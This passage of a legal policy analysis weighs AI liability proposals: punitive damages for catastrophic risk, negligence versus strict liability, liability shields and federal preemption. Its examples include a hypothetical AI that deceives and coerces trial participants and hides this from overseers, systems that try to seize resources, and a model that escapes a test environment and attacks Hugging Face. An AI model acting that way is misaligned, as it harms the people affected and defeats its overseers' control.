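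Ordinary damages cannot cover an uninsurable risk. The developer would go bankrupt, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts or survivors. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, though his article puts the insurable limit at $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that could show it had bought more cover.

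Since a court cannot collect after such a catastrophe, Weil wants it to collect after a near miss. In his main example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that releasing the system had carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm was

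0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The ordinary punitive multiplier makes up for injured people who never sue. Weil's version makes up for people who would have been injured if the system had failed in a worse way.

### The formula and its weights

Some injuries say more than others about the risk of a catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the money among claimants:

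S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is one claimant's punitive damages.
- N is the uninsurable harm that the defendant's conduct could have been expected to cause.
- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct.
- EP measures how far preventing this claimant's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable injuries.

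EP and EA are elasticities. If a measure that halves an injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If it cuts that risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 participants suffered because the system deceived them, with an elasticity of 1, and the other 50 because it misprinted their doses, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6. Each deceived participant receives

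$2 billion × ($100,000 ÷ $10 million) × (1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ $33.3 million

while each participant who took a wrong dose receives about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion.

| | Deception | Misprinted doses |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in expected catastrophic harm from halving these injuries | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Punitive damages saved if everyone receives an equal share | $500 million | $500 million |
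| Punitive damages saved under Weil's weights | $833 million | $167 million |

With equal shares, a developer that treated the award per injury as fixed would save the same amount by halving either the misprints or the deception. It would choose whichever was cheaper to halve, probably the misprints. The weights make preventing the deception five times as valuable as preventing the misprints, in line with the fivefold difference in catastrophic risk.

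Weil defines CT as expected harm, but suggests that a jury could estimate the harm the system has actually done. The two amounts differ when the near miss was not certain to happen. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, a developer that paid $2 billion each time it did would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Using the expected harm of $1 million for CT corrects this, but raises the total award to $20 billion, which few developers could pay.

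### Strict liability for frontier models

A claimant has to win before a jury can add punitive damages, and Weil thinks too many claimants would lose under negligence law. They would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to make a model reliable, no such precaution may exist. Courts also rarely ask whether the defendant should have been doing the activity in the first place. A driver who hits a pedestrian may be held liable for speeding, but not for making a pointless trip or choosing a heavy car. Weil expects courts to be equally reluctant to question the decision to release a model.

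Weil would therefore have courts treat the training and deployment of unpredictable, uncontrollable models as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares a developer to someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) made a similar case after the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that AI creates some risk to computer systems that no safeguard can fully remove. But Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a danger of physical harm, not of stolen data or financial loss. The Future of Life Institute also recommended strict liability to the European Commission for high-risk and general-purpose AI, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should*, an essay that criticises the idea.

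Weil accepts that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would extend strict liability significantly, but argues that it fits the reasons for the rule. Ryan Calo doubts that American courts would do this under current law, and Weil agrees that judges would first have to be persuaded of the danger.

A legislature could impose strict liability directly. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, which was before the state senate's judiciary committee in 2025 and would set a standard "similar to strict liability for AI harms". California has taken a much smaller step with Assembly Bill 316, which Ramakrishnan cites. It stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but a victim still has to prove the rest of the case. In autumn 2026, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that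 US senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused. Such liability could be strict or based on fault.

### Recklessness and the Constitution

Even under strict liability, most states would require malice or recklessness before a jury could award punitive damages. A developer that had taken every known precaution would not be reckless. Weil replies that the requirement makes little sense if the aim is deterrence, because compensation can be too low to deter a defendant whether or not it was reckless. Polinsky and Shavell published much the same argument in 1998, and courts did not adopt it. Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect courts to follow him either.

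*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his article, acknowledges that courts would also find it hard to drop the requirement for AI alone. A state legislature could do so, but it could not override the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages, which rest on the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, far above the nine-to-one ratio in *State Farm v. Campbell*. At nine to one, each participant would receive $900,000 in punitive damages, and the developer would pay $90 million for a $2 billion risk.

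Weil notes that some precedents support higher ratios. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. If courts counted the potential harm of an AI catastrophe in the same way, they could award far more than $20 million.

But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and said that potential harm meant potential harm to the claimant. Nearly all the victims of Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe would be outside the case. Jurors may still consider the danger to other people when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was, but that is different from charging the defendant for the whole risk.

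The low caps on fines in the frontier AI statutes might weaken the damages channel as well as the penalties. Under *BMW v. Gore* (1996), courts compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. A developer facing a $2 billion award could point out that California fines a company at most $1 million for breaking its safety framework.

Weil answers that due process largely requires fair warning, and that a statute announcing these awards in advance would provide it. This addresses the complaint about notice, but not the rule in *Philip Morris* about people outside the case. A legislature could probably avoid that rule by letting the attorney general seek the money as a civil penalty on behalf of everyone at risk, subject to the Constitution's separate ban on excessive fines. Weil does not insist that victims keep all the money, since he has suggested putting part of the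 punitive damages into an AI safety fund. But a penalty that the attorney general collects would no longer be damages, and the plan would depend on the state to enforce it.

### Can a jury price a catastrophe?

To estimate N, Weil would have experts list the ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If those chances were 10% and 2%, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, then

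10% × 2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Adding up the different routes gives a minimum for N, since the experts may have missed some. The jury has to use what a reasonable developer would have believed at the time of release, even though everybody knows by the time of the trial that the catastrophe did not happen.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that increases punitive damages with the number of danger signs on a checklist. This would give juries less discretion. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary, and that many of the signs, such as whether a system improves itself, are matters of degree.

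He also thinks that juries can make large errors without spoiling the incentive, as long as the errors are not biased in one direction. That is true only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose half of all juries would award nothing and the other half $4 billion. The average award is the correct $2 billion, but a developer worth $1 billion would pay only $500 million on average.

Weil's better reply is that regulators must also judge how large a risk is, and must do it earlier, before any model has failed. They must also decide what developers should do about it. Still, some rules need only a very rough estimate. An official can sensibly require a developer to keep logs of what its agents do without knowing whether the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.002% or 0.2%. In Weil's formula, that difference changes N from $20 million to $2 billion.

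### Missing and suppressed warnings

The plan depends on developers expecting some near misses, which Weil calls "warning shots". One might come from a system that aims to finish a single task even if it is caught afterwards, or from one that tries to seize money and computers but fails. There need not be many, and there might be none if the threat of liability made developers careful enough.

But the rarer the warnings are, the larger each award must be. With a $2 billion risk, a near miss that has a 10% chance requires an award of $20 billion, and one with a 1% chance requires $200 billion. At some point the award becomes too large to insure. Weil accepts that catastrophes without likely warnings would need other policies. Compulsory insurance is one, because a developer would pay the premium before anything went wrong.

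OpenAI's loss of control in July 2026 looks very much like one of Weil's near misses. If a jury found that the test had carried a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, N would be $10 million. Hugging Face's own repair costs may have been only a few hundred thousand dollars, so this would give it a much stronger reason to sue. The probability is invented, though, and each side's expert witnesses might put it a thousand times higher or lower.

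Developers might also learn to prevent the warnings without reducing the danger. A company could train a model never to deceive people in clinical trials but leave it prone to deceive them when more was at stake. Weil told AXRP that this worries him. He would use the weighting to address it, with the largest awards going to injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. The formula also keeps the total at N if the developer prevents only some of the compensable injuries.

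But if the developer prevents all of them, nobody can sue and it pays nothing, no matter how dangerous the model remains. The weights are also hard to estimate, because a jury would have to decide how a precaution against one kind of failure would have affected a much larger failure that nobody has seen.

Weil admits that damages also miss some harms entirely. Election interference rarely gives any voter a loss to sue over. And if Meta published a model, Chinese laboratories learned from it, and OpenAI responded to the competition by rushing out a dangerous system, no court would hold Meta liable for the harm OpenAI's system caused. Weil therefore thinks that direct regulation of openly published models may be necessary.

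### The case for putting regulation first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use damages as a stopgap until there is proper regulation, and then as a supplement to it. They doubt that victims could reliably prove causation when a developer, a company that adapted the model, an internet service and a user had all played a part. Strict liability would not solve this, because the victim would still have to connect the injury to the model. Harm spread over many victims or several states is also harder to litigate. When losses are very large, judges sometimes limit a defendant's liability because they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" burden unfair. Judges would be likely to object for the same reason to awards of several billion dollars for something that never happened.

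Lawsuits are slow, too. A case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle first, so courts have few chances to develop the law. Weil answers that a legislature could announce the rules in advance, and developers would respond to the prospect of liability without waiting for a verdict. This is a good answer, but it means his plan depends on legislation almost as much as regulation does.

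Damages also rely on companies to judge their own risks. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Four of them estimate the risk correctly and hold back. The fifth estimates it at 0.1% and releases its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. A safety rule that applied to all five would not depend on the fifth developer's judgement. Weil would require insurance so that a more cautious party also judges the risk, but no insurer yet sells cover for catastrophes of this size.

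Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that strict liability could stop useful releases. Suppose releasing a model that finds software flaws would earn its developer $500 million, bring $2 billion of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, and cause $1 billion of expected harm even with every reasonable precaution. Society would gain $1.5 billion overall. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $500 million from the release, so it would keep the model to itself. It would release the model under negligence, because it would not owe damages if it had taken reasonable precautions.

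Weil would rather have the government subsidise the wider benefits than excuse developers from paying for the harm. That could work if officials could identify the benefits and pay for them in time. He also argues that safety rules can hold back innovation at least as much as liability can, because some of them will be stricter than the danger justifies. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) defends liability against a related argument by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who fears that rules that differ between states would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers.

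### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan has since answered Weil in more detail. He argues that negligence law does consider the decision to release a dangerous product. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anybody to use. A court could say the same about an AI model. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. If a developer released such a model anyway and then made this argument, the jury might award punitive damages against it.

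He also thinks courts would help victims who could not prove exactly what a missing safety test would have changed. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The dose was wrong precisely because it raised the chance of such an injury, so the court allowed an inference that the overdose was to blame. A victim of an AI model could use similar reasoning with strong evidence of carelessness.

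Ramakrishnan's most important economic argument concerns bankruptcy. His example is a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between a basic, an advanced and a comprehensive safety programme. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the damages the developer would expect to pay.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Under strict liability | Under negligence, if advanced is enough | Under negligence, if only comprehensive is enough |
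|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $200m |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced one, but only if the court would accept that as reasonable care. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would choose the basic one instead. Yet the comprehensive programme is the best for society, with a total expected cost of $400 million, compared with more than $2 billion for the basic one.

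Weil's punitive damages could do better than either rule. If a near miss were certain, the developer would owe about $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so it would choose the latter. If a near miss had only a 1% chance, even an award that took everything the developer owned would add just $50 million to its expected costs, and the basic programme would again be the cheapest. Much of the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan therefore depends on how common near misses will be, which nobody knows.

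Liability can even make a failing company more reckless. Suppose Pellam has already caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the verdict. A risky new model might earn enough to save the company. If the model causes another disaster, the owners lose nothing more, because they were going to lose everything anyway.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan wants regulation mainly because lawsuits can punish a developer for learning about its own risks. Test results can help a victim prove that the model caused the injury. They can also prove that managers knew about the danger, which makes punitive damages possible.

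Suppose Pellam's model has a hidden fault that will cause $100 million in damage. A $1 million test would find the fault, and a $30 million repair would prevent half the damage.

| What Pellam does | Cost of test and repair | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | None | $20m, because one victim in five can prove a case | $20m |
| Tests and repairs | $31m | None, because it took reasonable care | $31m |
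| Tests but doesn't repair | $1m | $80m, because four victims in five can now prove a case | $81m |

Not testing is the cheapest choice for Pellam, even though the test and repair would save victims $50 million. If Pellam tests but doesn't make the repair, it also risks punitive damages.

*Catastrophic Liability* is more hopeful. Drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, it argues that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. The table shows how both views can be right. Once Pellam has made the repair, its records protect it, but a company that cares only about its costs would never have run the test.

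Other industries have the same problem. Makers of toxic substances have long had reasons to avoid studying them, but regulators often require these companies to test their products and report the dangers. Frontier AI is less regulated in this way, and the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

Strict liability would only partly solve this problem. Victims would no longer need test results to prove carelessness, but they would still need evidence that the model had caused the harm, so a developer would still have a reason not to create such evidence. The same incentive affects how a company releases a model. If Pellam runs the model on its own computers, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used it in an attack. Publishing the weights makes the model easier to misuse but may leave no such record. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold Pellam's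 choice of the riskier release against it.

### Making ignorance more expensive

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested requiring developers to investigate and document their risks, or letting them use such work as evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan now lists several further changes that a legislature could make:

- A developer that injured somebody would owe extra damages or a penalty if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident, or at least taken reasonable steps to do so.
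- It would also owe extra if it had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk.
- After a catastrophe, directors and senior officers could be personally liable if the company had hired no such investigators.
- The company and its leaders could face similar consequences if a comparable developer had used a precaution that might well have prevented the catastrophe.

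In the example, not testing saves Pellam $11 million. Only one victim in five can prove a case, so the extra damages for failing to investigate would have to exceed

$11 million ÷ 20% = $55 million

on top of the $100 million in compensation. That is a much smaller increase than Weil's awards require, and it would fall within the usual constitutional ratio. But all of these remedies depend on somebody suing successfully. If victims never discovered that Pellam's model had hurt them, Pellam would still be better off not testing.

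Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that changing liability alone is unlikely to be enough. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, but he now says they are emerging. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to let officials or independent experts check that they do it well, before anyone is hurt.

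Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, take a middle position on damages. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the type of AI and the harm. This avoids using one rule for both a chatbot's bad advice and a stolen model that helps someone make a weapon, but courts would have to decide where each category begins and ends.

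Weil and Ramakrishnan still disagree about how much regulators can achieve. Weil doubts that officials could write rules that would make a very capable model safe. Ramakrishnan asks, at a minimum, that they require developers to look for dangers, which is easier because officials don't need to know in advance how to fix them. This requirement would also help Weil's plan, because a jury could hardly estimate the risk of a catastrophe if the developer had never tested for it.

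## Proposals to trade one channel for another

Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan would give up any of the three channels, but some lawmakers and researchers want to trade part of one for more of another. A liability shield protects a developer that meets a safety standard from certain damages claims. Preemption removes state rules, usually in exchange for national ones. Both can strengthen regulation while leaving injured people with fewer claims.

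### The Illinois shield for disasters

Five months before Illinois enacted its frontier AI law, state senator Bill Cunningham filed a very different bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow the protocol until it released the model, and publish a summary of its test results.

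A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Oddly, a careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage in one of these ways could owe all of it, while one whose model did $1.1 billion would owe nothing. The frozen-food company could still sue Pellam, because $40 million of spoiled food is far below the shield's threshold.

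The shield would matter most to rich developers. If a company worth $300 billion has a one-in-500 chance each year of carelessly causing a $20 billion disaster, its expected damages are $40 million a year. SB 3444 would cut that to zero. A start-up with $50 million in assets can't lose more than those assets, so its expected loss from the same risk is only $100,000 a year, and the shield would hardly change its behaviour.

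Developers would not have to do much to earn this protection. The protocol must cover seven topics, including testing and cybersecurity, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. One topic is monitoring the model after release, yet the protection depends only on what the developer did before release. A developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's Code of Practice or by letting a federal agency test its models.

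The bill contains no fines. A developer that broke its protocol would lose the shield, but a court would discover the breach only when somebody sued after a disaster.

OpenAI endorsed the bill in April. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that this seemed to mark a change of strategy, since OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could make AI companies liable. OpenAI's spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology into people's hands. Weil told Fortune (2026) that it was "pretty indefensible" to give near-total protection in exchange for such a weak requirement.

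A victim could still win by proving recklessness, but it would be hard to prove that a developer ignored a danger it had never looked for. SB 3444 would therefore give developers another reason not to investigate their own models, which is Ramakrishnan's main worry about damages law.

Illinois's SB 3444 went to the panel on AI and social media on 18 February, the same day as a bill on product liability lawsuits against AI developers (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3502*, 2026). SB 3444 missed a deadline on 22 May and returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee, the last action recorded on its page (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The state instead enacted SB 315, which does not affect victims' other legal remedies.

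### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, people could not sue it in tort over harm caused by someone else's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

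If a developer broke the standards, the private body could withdraw the developer's protection. The commission could also revoke the body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer the body had certified. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since a disaster at one client could end the protection of all the others. But if a single body had certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence.

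Under this plan, if Pellam was certified and merely careless, the frozen-food company would lose its claim against Pellam because a criminal misused the model. Hugging Face would keep its claim against OpenAI. Ball's example of a harm outside the shield is a model that escapes a test environment and defrauds strangers, which is quite close to what happened a year later. Claims under consumer-protection and civil rights statutes would also survive. The chatbot cases would be harder to classify. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, and a certified developer would probably call that misuse.

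#### The case for certainty

Ball objects to tort law mainly because it is unpredictable. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, in whatever cases happened to come up. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition with China.

Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if somebody else is more to blame. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone in the United States, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, even if it played only a small part in the harm.

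Ball also compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. A phone company does not pay the victims of fraud committed by phone, and making it do so would come close to charging it for all the harm that people do to one another. But a phone company has no good way to stop a fraudulent call without listening to everyone's conversations, while an AI developer decides which requests its model will refuse and can watch for abuse if it runs the model itself. This difference weakens the comparison. Certification would also be voluntary, whereas the older networks, as Ball acknowledges, are among the most heavily regulated industries in the country.

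#### The reason to do better than the standard

A shield can also remove the reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose Pellam is certified and one of its engineers thinks of a $5 million safeguard that the certifier does not ask for. It would prevent $20 million of expected harm from misuse. Without the shield, and with only one victim in three able to win, the safeguard would save Pellam

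$20 million ÷ 3 ≈ $6.7 million

in damages, so Pellam would pay for it. With the shield it would save Pellam nothing.

The certifier might add the safeguard to its next set of standards, but in the meantime victims would bear the $20 million. Ball hopes that competing certifiers would improve on one another's methods, but they would also compete on price and convenience.

Ball suggests two weaker versions of the shield. One would protect developers only when the harm was below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage, whereas SB 3444 would protect them only when the harm was enormous. The other would have the court presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let the victim prove otherwise. This second version answers much of the objection, because the victim could point to the missing $5 million safeguard, and Pellam would therefore still have some reason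 to install it.

### Lessons from medical devices

American law already treats regulatory approval of some medical devices as a nearly complete defence. A 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing any device "requirement" that differs from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a balloon catheter that burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that the statute blocked his claims, because awarding damages under state law would also impose a requirement. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal rule and state law provides damages for it.

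This protection covers devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration after a full review, which takes its staff about 1,200 hours on average. Most devices reach the market through a quicker check, which took about 20 hours when the Court considered it in 1996, and their manufacturers can generally still be sued. The arrangement roughly fits Geistfeld's view that compliance should be a complete defence only when regulators have considered the whole danger. SB 3444 would protect AI developers without any official review.

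Even a serious review can miss a fault. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, a thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. The FDA treated it as a change to an earlier device and did not require a new clinical trial. Some of the wires fractured and gave patients painful, unnecessary shocks. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them. A federal court dismissed the patients' combined lawsuits because of *Riegel*, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Medtronic still settled with thousands of patients for about $268 million, so its legal protection was strong but incomplete. SB 3444's exemption for models that resemble an earlier one could let a similar fault through.

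Medical implants also provide some of the best evidence for a liability shield. When the manufacturer of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the raw materials. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them was so expensive that it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of new implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices. In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

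An AI developer is somewhat like DuPont when other companies build its model into their products, which supports Ball's worry about suing the richest company. But DuPont could not control its material after selling it, while a developer that runs its own model can change the safeguards every week.

When Congress has limited damages in other industries, it has sometimes given victims something in return. It capped the liability of reactor owners but requires them to pay into a compensation scheme. In 1986 it restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers and created a fund for people injured by vaccines. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the fund's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases. Neither SB 3444 nor Ball's plan includes such a fund.

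### Three federal plans to override state laws

The main argument for preemption is that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state. Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. This is less of a problem for frontier safety than for other AI rules because the three state laws on it are so similar.

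Congress has been unwilling to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The newer plans would override state laws in exchange for federal safety rules.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. In July they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In September Reuters reported that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third plan. Nobody had published its text, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

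| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Those with the most advanced models |
| What they must do | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, hire licensed assessors | Much the same, but only the largest need licensed assessors | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks |
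| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not public |
| Power to stop a model | A court injunction | An order from the Secretary of Commerce | A government power to block release |
| State laws it would override | Those "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | State AI laws, to an unknown extent |
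| Effect on common-law damages claims | Keeps them expressly | Probably keeps nearly all of them | Unknown |

#### What developers would face

The two House plans would make regulation and penalties considerably stronger. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, lists fines of up to $1 million a day, and both the federal and state attorneys general could enforce the draft's rules. Under California's statute, a single violation costs at most $1 million, however long it lasts. A year-long breach could cost up to $365 million under the federal plans, more than the $320 million it would take to make Pellam buy its security precaution. The threat would work only if the federal rules required the precaution or Pellam had promised it.

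The FRONTIER Act would also fix two weaknesses in the state laws. A company that has little revenue but spends more than $1 billion on AI would have the duties of a large developer. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. This rule would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Like the California DMV, the Secretary could restrict one use of a model without restricting its other uses.

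Developers would also gain some certainty, because nobody else in the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model on these grounds. No such limit existed on 12 June, when the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Bullock, who researches AI law, thinks the decision was legally questionable and gave the company no due process.

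### Could victims still sue?

They could under the June draft, which would keep common-law remedies. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says these include product liability claims. The law firm McGuireWoods reads the draft the same way in *The Great American AI Act* (2026). So the frozen-food company could still sue Pellam for negligence. It could no longer argue that Pellam had broken SB 53, but it could try arguing that Pellam had broken the federal duty to follow a published framework.

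Claims that depend on a state AI statute would be less secure. Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not only what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because it in effect regulated their operations, which only federal law could do. Similarly, a state law about how companies operate chatbots might in practice regulate how they train them. Bullock thinks some child-safety laws could be struck down for this reason. California's SB 243, which lets injured users sue over companion chatbots, could face the same challenge.

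The June draft might also block Weil's proposal for three years. Courts could still develop the common law, but Weil expects a legislature would have to act before juries could award damages for uninsurable risks. A state statute that made AI developers strictly liable would not be a common-law remedy, and a developer could argue that it specifically regulated the development of models.

For reasons like these, Bullock judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good, though he called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. One complaint was that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

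The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says it targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause expressly exempts state laws that protect minors, so the parts of SB 243 about children would stay in force. A state strict liability law would probably survive too, since it would not be about disclosure, audits or incident reports.

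But the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, unlike the June draft's, does not mention common-law claims. It bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on developers in those three areas. After *Riegel*, a developer could argue that a damages award is a "requirement". The argument should fail against most negligence claims, because the Act exempts generally applicable laws and a claim about weak safeguards does not concern disclosure. It would be stronger against a claim that a developer had failed to warn the public about a catastrophic danger, because that claim is about disclosure. Congress could settle the matter by copying the June draft's exception for common-law remedies.

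Without the text, nobody can tell whether the September plan would help victims or hurt them. If Congress created a federal duty of care, people injured in a catastrophe might use a breach of that duty as proof of negligence. But Congress could also make the government the only enforcer and bar state claims.

Preemption does not have to weaken damages. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a Barnes & Thornburg alert, describes a March draft bill from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn. The bill would override some state AI rules but make developers liable for failing to prevent foreseeable harm. States could still pass more protective laws, so the bill would set only a national minimum, and developers would still have to deal with differences between states.

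### Immunity for the people who check

The one real liability shield in the House plans protects assessors, not developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license "independent verification organizations" to judge whether the largest developers were controlling catastrophic risks well enough. Nobody could sue a licensed organisation over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious physical injury caused by its own wilful misconduct. A business that had lost only property therefore could not sue. Victims who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence, and an assessor that had followed the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

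This protection is sensible because a firm with a few dozen employees could not insure itself against a $1 billion claim. Without it, few firms might enter the business. Victims would lose little money, because the developer would still be liable and would usually be far richer.

Assessors could become lenient because developers would choose and pay them. Bullock warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for their income tend to compete by causing the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act would use licensing to prevent this. The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Losing its licence could ruin a small assessor, just as a lawsuit could. But officials would have to notice the failure, and without lawsuits they would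 get less help from victims and their lawyers.

### The position in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action. The June draft was never meant to pass in its original form, and in September the Senate negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

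Some Democrats instead want to strengthen damages claims. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October that a House Democrat had released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks. A bill could combine the two, since stricter federal rules do not require weaker damages claims.

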